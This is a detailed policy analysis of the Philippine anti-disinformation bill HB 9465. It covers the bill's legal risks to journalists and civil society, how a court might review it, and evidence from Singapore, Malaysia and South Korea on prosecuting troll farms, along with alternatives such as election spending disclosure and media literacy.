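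The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, is worried about disputes with no agreed answer. Its *HB 9465 will stop economic truths from being told* (2026) argues that economists can reach competing conclusions about poverty, jobs or inflation from the same facts. A poverty estimate that differs from the official one would be a poor basis for a conviction, because the researchers would presumably believe it and could explain their method. But a small research group might still drop a report if it expected to be investigated.

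Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by using one definition of falsehood, listing all the harms the law covers and defining a national security threat. "Reckless disregard" is less of a problem, since Philippine courts already use the idea in libel cases.

### Safeguards that begin after the investigation

Deinla's main objection is that most of the safeguards would help people only after an investigation has begun. By then, police may have seized a reporter's devices in a search, and a charity may have lost donors. She said the law could silence people even without a conviction. The Council for People's Development and Governance likewise argued in a position paper that the threat of 12 years in prison would stifle dissent long before a verdict.

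This chilling effect is plausible, particularly for freelancers and community journalists who have no legal department, but it is hard to measure because nobody can count the articles that reporters decide not to write. Roman's answer about frivolous suits does not fully address the objection, because the harm a weak case can do depends on the penalty. HB 9465 has a six-year minimum prison term, and Philippine law allows probation only for sentences of six years or less. Almost anyone convicted would therefore go to prison, whereas a judge can punish online libel with a fine alone.

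Prosecutors already have to find a reasonable certainty of conviction before they go to court. This requirement should stop some weak cases, but it would not stop investigators from questioning people or applying for warrants. Congress could require a senior prosecutor to approve investigations of journalists and advocacy groups. It could also let defendants ask for early dismissal, as the Supreme Court's rules do for environmental cases filed to harass the defendant.

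Legislators could also review enforcement regularly. House Bill 3799, an earlier disinformation bill, would have created a congressional committee to examine enforcement for signs of abuse, according to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news spreaders face P2-M fine under House bill* (2025). Published descriptions of HB 9465 do not mention such a committee. Such a committee would be a modest safeguard, because the president's allies might control it.

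The published list of exemptions protects "journalistic inquiry" and "investigative reporting" without saying who must do them, so it does not support some critics' view that the exemptions would mainly protect reporters with press accreditation. In practice, though, the police may be quicker to believe someone with a press card than a student with a Facebook page. Karol Ilagan, who chairs the journalism department at the University of the Philippines, told Cepeda that exemptions cannot guarantee much when everyone has the same right to speak.

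### Foreign-funded groups

Deinla called section 4(d), the clause on foreign operations, "dangerously broad" and said it raised risks for civil society groups, human rights defenders and independent media. Many of these groups accept foreign grants, meet diplomats or send information to the United Nations, and some of this might count as coordination with a foreign state.

Suppose a human rights group uses a European embassy's grant to investigate killings by soldiers, and its report gives the wrong number of deaths. The group would have coordinated with a foreign state in the ordinary sense of the word. It would be innocent if the error was an honest mistake, and more clearly so if the Manila Bulletin is right that the disinformation must also threaten national security. But an official could announce an investigation into a "foreign-backed" group with little more evidence than the grant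 agreement.

Rappler has faced this kind of accusation. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission revoked its licence, saying that an investment by Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investor, had given foreigners control over a news company. The Constitution reserves mass media ownership for Filipinos. Rappler kept publishing while it fought the case, and the Court of Appeals overturned the order in 2024, but a smaller newsroom might have closed during those six years.

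The clause could target covert operations without threatening ordinary grants if it applied only to people who followed a foreign government's instructions and hid the connection. It would then still cover a strategist secretly working for an embassy, but not a charity that named its donors in its annual report.

### A government that also takes part in politics

A judge would decide whether a statement was false, as judges already do in libel and fraud cases, though many critics say the bill would make the state the "arbiter of truth". The executive would decide whose statements to investigate.

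The government's current campaign against fake news shows how such a law could be misused. The Presidential Communications Office runs the government's anti-fake news desk and also promotes the president and his policies, so it is more likely to notice a false story that hurts him than one that helps him. Flores and Porcalla (2026), in *PCO steps up drive vs fake news*, reported in October that Communications Secretary Lino Cayetano had promised a stronger campaign and closer cooperation with media organisations.

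Deinla argued that the state is not neutral, since politicians hire the same consultants and influencers they now propose to regulate. She also compared Section 16 of the bill with Section 9. Section 16 requires government agencies to correct misleading public statements within a reasonable time but sets no penalty if they don't, while Section 9 sets a prison term of six to 12 years for individual offenders. The sections deal with different conduct, because an agency's uncorrected error may be innocent. An official who deliberately published a dangerous lie could presumably be charged with the main offence too, but another part of the government would have to bring the case.

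Even fair enforcement might look partisan. VERA Files found that most of the false narratives it monitored after Rodrigo Duterte's arrest favoured him, so an honest prosecutor might charge more Duterte supporters than Marcos supporters during such a period. The public would have trouble telling this apart from a campaign against the opposition. An agency with independent leadership would be easier to trust, particularly if it published its reasons for dropping cases.

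The sponsors also cannot know who will enforce the law after the 2028 presidential election, whose winner will take charge of the NBI. Lian Buan of Human Rights Watch warned that anyone in office could use the bill's language against opponents, according to CMFR.

### Would journalists face heavier penalties?

The clearest source for this claim is House Bill 3799, which Representatives Rufus and Maximo Rodriguez filed in 2025. It would have made an offence more serious if the offender was a public official, a journalist or an influencer with more than 50,000 followers who knowingly exploited their platform. The maximum penalty was 12 years in prison or a fine of 2 million pesos.

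It is unclear whether HB 9465 contains anything similar. HB 3799 has the same title as Sandro Marcos's original bill and defines "fake news" in almost the same words, so some provisions may have come from a shared draft. Carlo Nazareno's warning about "media personalities" may therefore refer to one of these earlier texts.

The Rodriguez provision would apply only to someone already guilty of deliberately spreading false information. There is a case for punishing a lie more severely if it reaches a million people, but that case depends on audience size, and a journalist at a small provincial newspaper may reach fewer people than a celebrity chef. Naming a profession in a criminal law would also encourage investigators to see reporters as suspects.

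### What happened under earlier laws

By May 2022, complainants had filed about 3,700 online libel charges, according to Justice Department figures in *Why journalists, media literacy advocates oppose anti-fake news bills*, from the state research institute PIDS. Of these charges, 1,317 had reached trial, 1,131 had been dismissed and 12 had led to convictions. That is about one conviction for every 300 charges, though many cases were still pending. The figures don't show how many of the accused were journalists, and many were probably private individuals in personal quarrels. They suggest that online libel charges have often led to long cases without a conviction.

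The best-known conviction is that of Rappler's co-founder Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, and its former researcher Reynaldo Santos Jr. A Manila court found them guilty of online libel in 2020 over an article about the businessman Wilfredo Keng. Rappler had published the article in May 2012, before the Cybercrime Prevention Act existed, but prosecutors treated a 2014 spelling correction as a new publication. The Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in 2022, and Ressa and Santos appealed to the Supreme Court. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that online libel complaints have a one-year time limit. Keng had filed his complaint about five years after the article first appeared.

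More recently, police arrested a former broadcaster for online libel over allegedly fabricated medical records of President Marcos, Chua reported. Punishing him is not obviously an attack on free speech if he invented the records, but it is much harder to defend if he received them from someone else and believed they were real. The case also shows that the government can already respond forcefully to a story about the president's health.

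**Red-tagging**, the practice of publicly linking people to the communist insurgency, does not require a criminal charge, although one may follow. The label alone can be dangerous because soldiers or vigilantes may act on it. In a decision made public in 2024, the Supreme Court said red-tagging threatens a person's right to life, liberty and security. It granted protection proceedings to Siegfred Deduro, an activist and former congressman whom the military had linked to the rebels. Later that year, a Quezon City court ordered two commentators to pay about 2 million pesos to the television journalist Atom Araullo for red-tagging him. Araullo signed the July statement.

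In theory, HB 9465 could help victims of red-tagging. Falsely calling a teacher a rebel commander may put her life at risk, which is one of the bill's examples of public harm. But she would have to persuade investigators that the author wanted that result, and if the author was an army officer, she would be asking one part of the executive to act against another. An official could also use the bill against her, adding a serious criminal charge to the kind of accusation Tinio described.

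The human rights group Karapatan and Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center both compare HB 9465 with the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020. Daduya told Cepeda that the Act also had reassuring language and a strict test of intent, but that the authorities have since used it to prosecute critics as terrorists by association. The following cases are not exhaustive.

| Person or group | Accusation | Outcome |
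|---|---|---|
| Japer Gurung and Junior Ramos, two indigenous Aeta men | Terrorism, over a 2020 clash in which a soldier died | A court dismissed the case in July 2021, after they had spent almost a year in jail |
| Hailey Pecayo, a youth activist who helped investigate a child's death during an army operation | Soldiers said she had joined rebels in a clash | Prosecutors dismissed the complaint |
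| Four leaders of the Cordillera Peoples Alliance, an indigenous rights group | The Anti-Terrorism Council, a government body, listed them as terrorists in 2023 | The government froze their assets without a trial |
| Frenchie Mae Cumpio, a community journalist | Financing terrorism | A court convicted her in January 2026, after nearly six years in detention |

Cumpio's case is the most serious for the press, but it does not show how the 2020 Act has been used. Police arrested her in February 2020, months before the Act became law, and financing terrorism is an offence under a separate 2012 statute. Press freedom groups regard the case as persecution, while the court found her guilty of a specific crime. She was detained for a long time before the verdict.

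The comparison with terrorism law has limits, because HB 9465 would not let a council freeze anyone's bank account and its main offence is bailable. The bill resembles terrorism law in how cases begin. The 2020 Act's strict test of intent may have helped Gurung, Ramos and Pecayo in the end, but it did not keep soldiers from accusing them.

### How the Supreme Court would review the law

Opponents could probably challenge HB 9465 before prosecutors charged anyone. Philippine courts normally wait for a real case, but they make an exception for laws that may deter people from lawful speech. In this kind of case, called a facial challenge, the court examines the law's text rather than one person's conduct.

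A law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it forbids. Such a law gives speakers no fair warning and leaves officials free to decide what it means. A clear law can still be overbroad. A ban on all posts about typhoons would be easy to understand, but it would stop accurate warnings as well as false ones. Because HB 9465 punishes people for what they say, the Court would probably also ask whether the restriction serves a compelling government interest and is the least restrictive way to do so.

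The closest precedent is *Calleja v. Executive Secretary*, the Court's ruling of 7 December 2021 on the Anti-Terrorism Act. It dealt with 37 petitions and upheld most of the Act, including the main definition of terrorism. The Court also upheld the offence of inciting to terrorism, but read it to cover only speech meant to bring about imminent terrorism and likely to do so.

By 12 votes to 3, however, the justices struck down part of a safeguard for protest, advocacy and dissent. Under the Act, these were not terrorism if they were "not intended" to cause death or serious harm, endanger a life or create a serious risk to public safety. This wording implied that a protest might be terrorism if the authorities thought the protesters had the wrong intention, and it left the protesters to prove otherwise. The Court found it vague and overbroad. By 9 votes to 6, it also struck down one of the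 ways the Anti-Terrorism Council could list people as terrorists.

This matters for HB 9465 because its exemptions for honest errors and humour have conditions too. A court might worry that these conditions would make an uncorrected error or an unlabelled joke look like a crime. The sponsors could reply that prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the offence. The government had a similar argument in *Calleja* and lost on that clause, so removing the conditions would be safer.

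The main offence has a better chance of surviving a court challenge because it requires a guilty state of mind, and merely causing confusion or offending people is not enough. The Court might still narrow "materially assist", given its concern in *Disini* about people who only react to a post. It might also require a real likelihood of harm, as it did for inciting to terrorism. Suan's "demonstrable nexus", now only a sponsor's explanation, would then become a binding rule.

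A favourable ruling would not prevent selective enforcement. The Court upheld most of the Anti-Terrorism Act in 2021, and officials listed the four Cordillera leaders under it two years later. People who thought officials had misused HB 9465 would each have to bring their own case.

### The international standard

The Philippines ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1986. Article 19 protects freedom of expression but allows some restrictions, for example to protect other people's rights, national security or public health. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has explained that a restriction must meet tests of legality, necessity and proportionality:

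- **Legality:** the law must be precise enough for people to know what they may say.
- **Necessity:** the restriction must serve a permitted aim that a milder measure would not achieve.
- **Proportionality:** the burden on speech must not be excessive for that aim.

Human Rights Watch thinks HB 9465 falls far short because of its vague terms and long prison sentences. That criticism is too sweeping on legality, because the bill's requirements of knowledge and intent are fairly precise, although it does not define a threat to national security.

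The bill is weaker on necessity. Deinla argues that if labels, corrections and limits on amplification can protect the public, the state must explain why it also needs prison sentences. That is hard to do for most political falsehoods. But a label would do little about a false evacuation order during a typhoon, because people may act on it within minutes, so the case for a criminal offence limited to such emergencies is stronger.

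The six-year minimum is the clearest proportionality problem. A judge would have to sentence a 19-year-old who posted one malicious rumour to at least six years in prison, the same minimum that would apply to a strategist who ran a large network. The UN's expert on free expression has urged governments not to punish online content with disproportionate fines or imprisonment, because such penalties have a chilling effect on free expression.

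These standards have had limited influence on Philippine courts. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee found that the Philippines had violated Article 19 by imprisoning Alexander Adonis, a radio broadcaster, for libel. The Supreme Court considered that finding in *Disini* but kept libel a crime, saying the committee had not required the country to decriminalise it. In January 2026 the Commission on Human Rights, an independent state body, supported bills to decriminalise ordinary and online libel.

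As a senator, President Marcos filed a bill to remove the extra punishment for online libel, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Marcos files bill to scrap stiffer penalty for cyber libel* (2013). His son's bill would set a higher minimum sentence than the one the president objected to.

### The picture of Matibag as a dog

On 25 June 2026, former congressman Mike Defensor posted an edited image on Facebook showing Matibag as a dog. Defensor called him "Melvin mati-pug" and apologised to the owners of cute pugs. The NBI was planning to file human trafficking charges against Defensor, his wife and two of their children over a karaoke bar that authorities had raided in April. Defensor denied the allegations and called the case political, according to Mitra (2026), in *Defensor fires back at NBI Chief, mocks Matibag in social media post*.

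The image should be lawful under HB 9465. Nobody would take it as a claim that the NBI director is a dog, so it contains no false information. An insult to one official also does not threaten a life or a public service, and the exemption for satire would apply. Defensor might face legal trouble only if the bill bans all unlabelled manipulated media, as one reading of Rappler's summary suggests.

In the same post, Defensor also made the serious allegation that Matibag had harassed 18 marines who had spoken about corruption in flood control projects. The allegation would not count as satire just because it appeared beside a joke. The bill's protection for criticism of public officials would be more relevant, and damage to Matibag's reputation would not count as public harm. If the allegation were false and Defensor knew it, Matibag could file a libel complaint.

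The table changes the post to show where the satire exemption would stop helping.

| Post | Would the satire exemption apply? | Likely result under HB 9465 |
|---|---|---|
| The dog picture | Yes | Lawful |
| A labelled AI cartoon in which Matibag barks at witnesses | Yes | Lawful |
| A realistic, unlabelled video in which Matibag orders agents to plant evidence | Doubtful, because viewers may believe it | Probably not an offence unless the aim was wider public harm; libel is possible |
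| A fake NBI notice telling hospitals to turn away flood victims, posted to cause chaos | No | An offence |

If Matibag objected to the dog picture, his own bureau could open the investigation. Its agents could ask Defensor who had made the image and apply for a warrant to search his phone, while the bureau was also preparing the trafficking case against his family. A judge might refuse the warrant because the picture is plainly a joke. The decision would be less obvious for the allegation about the marines. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring another agency to handle complaints about speech criticising the NBI or its director.

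## Would a criminal law reduce organised deception?

HB 9465 would probably deter some Philippine agencies from spreading dangerous lies. It would do much less about the clients who pay them, operators abroad, or campaigns built on praise and mockery. Singapore has had a broader law since 2019, but by July 2026 Singapore had never used the law's power to restrict fake accounts that act together. South Korea has imprisoned the organisers of online manipulation and a politician who took part, but under laws that didn't require proof that any message was false.

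### From an account to a client

To convict a troll farm's client, prosecutors would have to link the accounts to their operators and the operators to the client. They would also have to prove that the client knew about the lie, or at least suspected it, and wanted the harm. In the invented case of the poisoned rice, in which a senator pays an agency to wreck a rival governor's relief effort, prosecutors would need evidence for each of these points.

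Investigators would start with the platform's records of login times, devices, IP addresses and phone numbers. If 200 accounts log in from the same six phones, one group almost certainly runs them. But investigators can't tell from these records who was typing. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one IP address, and workers can share passwords. A registered SIM card leads to a name, but the person using the card may have bought it from someone else. Prosecutors would usually need a seized phone, a work schedule or a witness.

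Payment records could link the operators to the agency and the agency to the senator, but a 1955 Philippine law keeps bank deposits confidential with few exceptions, such as bribery cases and lawsuits over the deposited money. Published descriptions of HB 9465 do not mention a new exception. A search of the agency's office might turn up invoices instead, but an invoice for "digital marketing" would not prove that the senator had bought a troll operation.

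The reports an agency sends to show that it delivered the promised likes and comments may be the best evidence of what a client knew. A monthly report that quoted the poisoned-rice posts and counted their shares would be hard for the senator to explain away. To avoid leaving such evidence, a careful client would ask only for totals or for a briefing in person.

A New York case shows that an investigation can identify who funded a deceptive campaign without leading to action against them. In 2021 the state's attorney general found that broadband companies had funded a US$4.2 million campaign that sent a federal regulator more than 8.5 million comments. The campaign's contractors had used real people's names without their consent. Three marketing companies paid more than US$4 million in settlements. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the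 fraud, and took no action against them.

Insiders could fill some of these gaps. Former employees helped Reuters expose InfinitUs, and Philippine courts can drop charges against one defendant so that he or she can testify against the others. The court must find that the testimony is necessary, that other evidence supports it, and that the witness does not appear to be the most guilty. The last condition may rule out the strategist, who usually knows who the client is. An account operator would easily meet it but often doesn't have that information.

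Protecting whistleblowers would help. BusinessWorld reported in 2025 on an earlier House bill that would have protected people who reported troll farms and created a task force to investigate the farms. The published accounts of HB 9465 mention neither measure.

A criminal law would be weakest against operations run partly from abroad. According to Reuters' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of elections* (2026), Taiwan's security agency believes Beijing places stories in state media and then spreads them through troll networks and public relations firms. Philippine prosecutors could charge a local firm that did such work, but the officials who ordered it would be out of reach. If the client is an embassy, its diplomats have immunity, and the government can do little more than expel them.

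Extradition would not help much either. A country normally hands someone over only for conduct that is also a crime under its own law. The United States has no general offence of spreading false information, and its constitution protects many false statements, so it would be unlikely to extradite a vlogger for breaking HB 9465.

### Would only the low-paid workers be caught?

According to CMFR, media groups fear that the bill would punish individual users, the "small fry", and leave the networks and platforms alone. The sponsors can reply that the main offence expressly covers anyone who finances or directs false information. Both claims can be true, because prosecutors may have enough evidence to charge individual users but not the people who finance or direct the networks.

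Some invented numbers illustrate why a client could be harder to convict than an operator. Suppose investigators have a 70% chance of identifying an operator, then a 50% chance of tracing the agency, a 30% chance of finding the client, and a 30% chance of proving the client's knowledge and intent. The chance of convicting the client is the product of all four, or about 3%. To convict the operator, they need only the identification and proof of the operator's own knowledge and intent. If the chance of that proof is also 30%, the operator's chance of conviction is 21%, about seven times the client's.

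The intent requirement protects workers who post without reading much. It may even mean that nobody is convicted, because the operator didn't understand the plan and prosecutors can't prove that the client did. But an operator who can't afford a lawyer may still plead guilty to avoid a long trial, while a senator would fight the case for years.

The NBI's complaints over the "polvoron" video and the spliced clip of Santiago also suggest that it would pursue visible people first. A new offence would not change this unless the bureau hired financial investigators and was willing to spend a year investigating one network. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by offering operators leniency in return for evidence and publishing how many clients, strategists and operators they charge.

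In early 2025, when the Presidential Communications Office was asking for a regulator to weed out troll armies, its undersecretary Clarissa Castro argued that whoever pays for a message is the one speaking. "When people are paid to speak baseless defamation, that's not freedom of expression," she said. Her claim goes too far as law, since courts also protect paid newspaper columnists and advertisers. But if she is right about who is speaking, it makes little sense to prosecute the person who earns 20,000 pesos a month but not the client.

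### Who might be deterred

In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught discourages crime more than the length of the sentence does. Raising the maximum sentence from six years to 12 may therefore do little to deter troll farms if they think the NBI will never find them.

Established agencies are probably the easiest to deter. A strategist with a day job in advertising has commercial clients and a reputation to protect, and a police search could ruin the business even if the case failed. Some agencies would refuse the poisoned-rice job, or ask a lawyer to read the script first. A committed supporter who posts for free has less to lose, and a foreign intelligence service has almost nothing to lose.

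Other agencies would change their methods. Many campaigns had already moved from false claims to satire and innuendo by 2022, and a law that punishes harmful falsehoods would give others a reason to follow. Filipinos might then see fewer false reports of bank failures and more comments from fake users. That would still be an improvement, because a false report can start a bank run, unlike a fake compliment, but the troll farms would stay in business.

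### Singapore's law in numbers

Philippine supporters of regulation cite Singapore most often as an example. Representative Zia Alonto Adiong called for the Philippines to be more like Singapore, according to Manila Bulletin's *Social media regulation?* (2025). Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) took effect in October 2019. Ministers can order a correction notice beside a false statement if they think this is in the public interest, and they can order platforms to block content or accounts.

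Official figures in the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) cover 92 cases:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Orders to the author or publisher to post a correction | 146 |
| Orders to a platform to show a correction to users who saw the falsehood | 39 |
| Orders to publish a general correction | 5 |
| Orders to internet providers to block access | 5 |
| Orders to a platform to disable access to a repeat offender's page | 3 |
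| Orders to stop communicating a falsehood | 0 |
| Orders to restrict fake accounts, bots or coordinated inauthentic behaviour | 0 |

The last row is the most relevant to the Philippines. Singapore's ministers have a power designed for troll farms and have not used it in nearly seven years. Singapore may have few domestic troll farms, or officials may prefer to ask platforms informally to remove them. Either way, Singapore's experience provides almost no evidence that such a law breaks up networks.

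Most of the orders have gone to people whose names the government already knew. Goh (2024), in *Five years of Pofma*, examined 163 orders issued by June 2024. The blogger Alex Tan and pages he managed had received 27, the news site The Online Citizen and its successor 21, and the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam 12. Together, those three account for more than a third. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told Goh that officials could do little about anonymous messages during the pandemic because there was nobody to receive an order.

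Every platform that received a correction order complied. Officials most often acted within a day of the original post, though the average was 6.25 days. The system has been less successful at stopping repeat offenders. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said The Online Citizen had received 25 correction orders over six years and was still publishing falsehoods. The ministry responded by requiring a printed correction in The Straits Times as well. The orders still work if the aim is only to put the government's reply beside the claim, but it is hard to call them a deterrent.

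The same pattern appeared when nearly 300 Chinese-language AI videos on YouTube spread invented stories about the fall of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and drew millions of views. Ministers issued no orders, and the minister in charge, Josephine Teo, said residents would see that the stories were fabricated, according to The Online Citizen's *POFMA and the arithmetic of selective truth* (2026). The site has an obvious grievance against the law, but the official count supports its complaint that the government had not used the powers aimed at coordinated accounts.

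Criminal charges came late. The first person charged with a crime under the Act was Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a 59-year-old man who posted videos on TikTok, according to Human Rights Watch's *Singapore* (2026). Singapore Police Force's *Man to be charged with offences under the Penal Code and POFMA* (2026) lists three counts of communicating false statements, two of defamation and one of attempting to promote racial ill will. Each false-statement charge carries up to five years in prison, according to Tan's *Man charged under POFMA over alleged false statements in TikTok videos* (2026). The following month, prosecutors charged a woman with ignoring an order to correct posts about the death penalty, according to the POFMA Office's *Woman to be charged with an offence* (2026). The outcome of both cases is unclear, and neither concerns a network.

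Singapore's offence is also easier to prove than the one in HB 9465. According to LawPlayer's *Communication of false statements of fact in Singapore*, prosecutors there need to show only that the accused knew or had reason to believe that a statement was false and likely to cause one of the listed harms, such as damage to public health or influence on an election. Philippine prosecutors would have to show that the accused meant to cause serious harm. If Singapore took more than six years to bring its first case, a narrower Philippine offence could also go unused for a long time.

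Jonathan Corpus Ong, who now heads the Sigla Research Center, argues that Singapore's law doesn't transfer to the Philippines because the context is different, according to Cepeda. Singapore has about 6 million people and one party has governed it since 1959, so a minister who issues an order rarely has to fear that a rival will soon hold the same power. The Philippines has nearly 20 times as many people, and the rival Marcos and Duterte camps both have supporters who run covert campaigns. A minister there would be ruling on posts about political opponents who might control the ministry after the next election.

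Goh's article also cites a survey taken after Singapore's 2020 election. Of about 2,000 people, 39% were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced online falsehoods, 41% were neutral and 20% disagreed. The survey measured public confidence, which could be high or low regardless of the law's effect.

### Malaysia's short experiment

Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, a month before a general election. The maximum penalty was six years in prison and a fine of 500,000 ringgit. The Act covered news that was "wholly or partly false" and, like HB 9465, also punished people who financed it.

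The only well-known conviction, of a Danish visitor named Salah Salem Saleh Sulaiman, involved no network or financier. He had posted a video claiming that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting in Kuala Lumpur. Police said they had arrived in eight. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to a week in jail and a fine of 10,000 ringgit. He could not pay the fine, so he spent a month in jail instead.

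Police also investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, under the Act, after he said that someone had sabotaged his plane. Days later he won the election and became prime minister. His coalition tried to repeal the law that year, but its opponents had a majority in the upper house and blocked the repeal. Parliament approved it in December 2019. In 2021 a later government used an emergency decree to create similar offences again for several months, covering false news about Covid-19 and the state of emergency.

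The Act was in active use for about a month, too short to measure deterrence. But the authorities quickly found their first offender, a tourist with a phone. HB 9465 would probably not have covered him, because it requires intent to cause serious public harm.

### Has any country prosecuted a troll farm?

There is no well-documented conviction anywhere for running a troll farm as such. The best-known prosecutions relied on other offences.

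| Case | Main charges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018: the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, with 13 people and two related companies | Conspiracy to defraud the United States; also identity theft and bank fraud for some | No individual is known to have stood trial; prosecutors dropped the case against the two related companies in 2020 |
| United States, 2023: 34 Chinese police officers accused of using fake accounts to harass dissidents | Conspiracy to threaten and harass | All were believed to be in China |
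| South Korea: an intelligence agency's online campaign before the 2012 election | Illegal political activity and breach of election law | Four years in prison for the agency's former director |
| South Korea: the "Druking" case, over manipulated comments on news sites | Obstructing business by interfering with computers | Three years for the organiser and two for a provincial governor |

The American cases made much evidence public, including job titles, budgets and instructions to staff. They may also have made it harder for the defendants to travel. But prosecutors could not arrest people whom Russia and China would not hand over.

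South Korea did much better because its investigators could reach the suspects and important records. In the second case, a blogger known as Druking used software to add likes to comments on Naver, the country's main web portal. Naver, a Korean company, asked the police to investigate. The courts also convicted Kim Kyoung-soo, an ally of then-president Moon Jae-in, of conspiring with Druking. Kim denied it, but computer logs showed the software running while he was visiting Druking's office. Prosecutors did not have to show that any of the comments were untrue.

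The intelligence case was slower. It began in 2012, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sent it back for another hearing because a lower court had wrongly accepted files from an agent's email that listed Twitter accounts. The former director's conviction became final in 2018, more than five years after the case began, even though the state had full access to its own agency's staff and offices.

Philippine legislators could learn from the choice of offences. A law against using software or false identities to inflate likes and comments would cover all 200 accounts in the invented case, even if they posted only praise. It would need careful limits, because fans and campaign volunteers also agree to like the same post, and they don't misrepresent the number of supporters if each person uses their own account.

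### Following the money in campaigns

Election spending rules reach clients more directly, because they hold the candidate responsible for what the campaign spends, whether or not a post is true. Philippine law already limits this spending and requires candidates to report it. A presidential candidate may spend 10 pesos per registered voter, which came to about 670 million pesos in 2022. Influencers who supported Marcos accounted for 351 million pesos in the lower estimate by Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues. If his campaign had paid all of that, which nobody has shown, it would have used about half his limit.

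Comelec has already used the rules to remove one powerful politician. In 2014 it disqualified Emilio Ramon Ejercito, the governor of Laguna province, for spending more than 20 million pesos on a campaign with a limit of about 4.6 million. The Supreme Court upheld the decision. Ejercito said that a supporter had paid for his television advertisements without his knowledge, but the broadcaster's contracts carried his signed acceptance.

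Comelec had those contracts because broadcasters must submit them. Congress could place the same duty on influencers and agencies, with penalties for both sides of an undeclared deal. Some would lie, but the client would then have signed a false declaration, which is easier to prove than intent to harm the public. Congress would also need to cover spending before the campaign period, which starts 90 days before a national election. Under a 2009 Supreme Court ruling, a politician is not legally a candidate until then, so earlier spending largely escapes the limits.

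Disclosure rules need enforcement. When European authorities checked 576 influencers for a review published in 2024, nearly all had posted commercial content but only one in five consistently disclosed it. The *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), a bill introduced in the US House in June 2026, would require a clear notice on internet content that political committees pay for. It would exempt employees who post on their own accounts, unless posting is their main duty. A Philippine version would need a similar exception, and politicians' offices would probably try to exploit it by giving their account operators other job titles.

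HB 9465 requires platforms to make disclosures, but published accounts of the bill mention no such duty for influencers or their clients. Platforms miss many advertisements that buyers do not declare. Victor Le Pochat and colleagues estimated that Facebook's checks in 2020 and 2021 missed 61% more undeclared political advertisements worldwide than they caught. A public archive of advertisements still helps journalists compare what candidates report with what they bought.

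### Public money and public records

SB 1490 would ban the use of public money for coordinated disinformation, but HB 9465 doesn't appear to. The election code already forbids spending public funds on a campaign, and anti-graft laws cover some other misuse, so a specific ban would help mainly between elections.

A 2021 audit shows why public records matter. The Commission on Audit questioned the presidential communications office, then under Rodrigo Duterte, about 375 contract workers who had cost about 70 million pesos in a year. Senators asked whether some of them were trolls, and the office denied it. The audit could not settle whether they were, but it gave the senators numbers and dates to ask about.

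A freedom of information law would let journalists request contracts and job descriptions without waiting for an auditor. An executive order has given Filipinos a right to request records since 2016, but it binds only the executive branch, so it does not cover Congress or many local governments. Bulatlat reported that both chambers of Congress had passed their own versions of a broader law by June 2026. The Council for People's Development and Governance wants Congress to give such measures priority over HB 9465.

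HB 9465 directs agencies to improve public access to information, according to Manila Bulletin, but this is weaker than giving citizens a right they can enforce. There is little direct evidence that freedom of information laws reduce disinformation. Here they would mainly help expose troll farms that the government pays for, but private clients would not have to disclose anything.

### Teaching people to recognise deception

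Nikko Balbedina, who advised the House on the bill, told Rappler that schools should teach media literacy from the earliest years. HB 9465 would do some of this by strengthening media and digital literacy education through the education department and the higher education commission.

The evidence is better for long courses in spotting misinformation than for short ones. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that a list of tips for spotting false news improved people's ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among highly educated Indians, but had no clear effect in a rural Indian sample. Sumitra Badrinathan (2021) gave adults in the Indian state of Bihar an hour of training at home and found no overall improvement. She and other researchers later tested a months-long classroom course with more than 13,000 Bihar teenagers. The students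 got better at judging health information and were still better months later, and their parents improved too.

A Philippine course might work as well, but it would take years to reach most voters. It would also help more with false claims than with crowds of fake accounts. A student can learn to check whether a typhoon warning came from the weather bureau, but can't tell from the words "I love this president" whether the person posting them is real.

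### Separate laws for separate harms

The Daily Guardian column *Countering disinformation through legislation* proposes separate laws for libel, election manipulation and foreign interference. This would let Congress write a test that fits each harm. The test in an election law could be whether a candidate hid a payment, and the test in a foreign interference law could be whether a firm hid its client.

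The Philippines already has a law of the second kind, the Foreign Agents Act of 1979, which requires people who do political work for foreign clients to register. If the evidence against InfinitUs is accurate, a duty to register would fit its conduct better than HB 9465, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that praise for China's coast guard was false. Several narrow laws would take longer to pass than one broad one, and Congress has been slow even with its priorities. But opponents could support one narrow law without accepting the rest, which might make the least controversial parts easier to pass.

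### Oplan Kontra Fake News

The Presidential Communications Office began a campaign in March 2026 called "Oplan Kontra Fake News", or Operation Against Fake News, according to Chua. Its newspaper partners help counter false stories, and staff at its reporting desk assess posts that the public flags before passing any to other agencies.

The public corrections may help. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and found that they reduced belief in false claims, usually for more than two weeks. The effect in the Philippines may depend on who issues the correction. A Duterte supporter is unlikely to trust one from President Marcos's press office, and may trust a newspaper less if it works with that office.

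The campaign is less suited to troll farms. People report individual posts, so the desk will tend to find whatever is most visible or offensive. A network of 200 accounts posting compliments may never prompt a complaint. It is unclear how many reports the desk has received, how many concerned false stories that favoured the president, or whether any led investigators to a paying client. The office could publish those figures without a new law. It could also share details of suspected networks with independent researchers, who would have less reason to overlook accounts that support the government.
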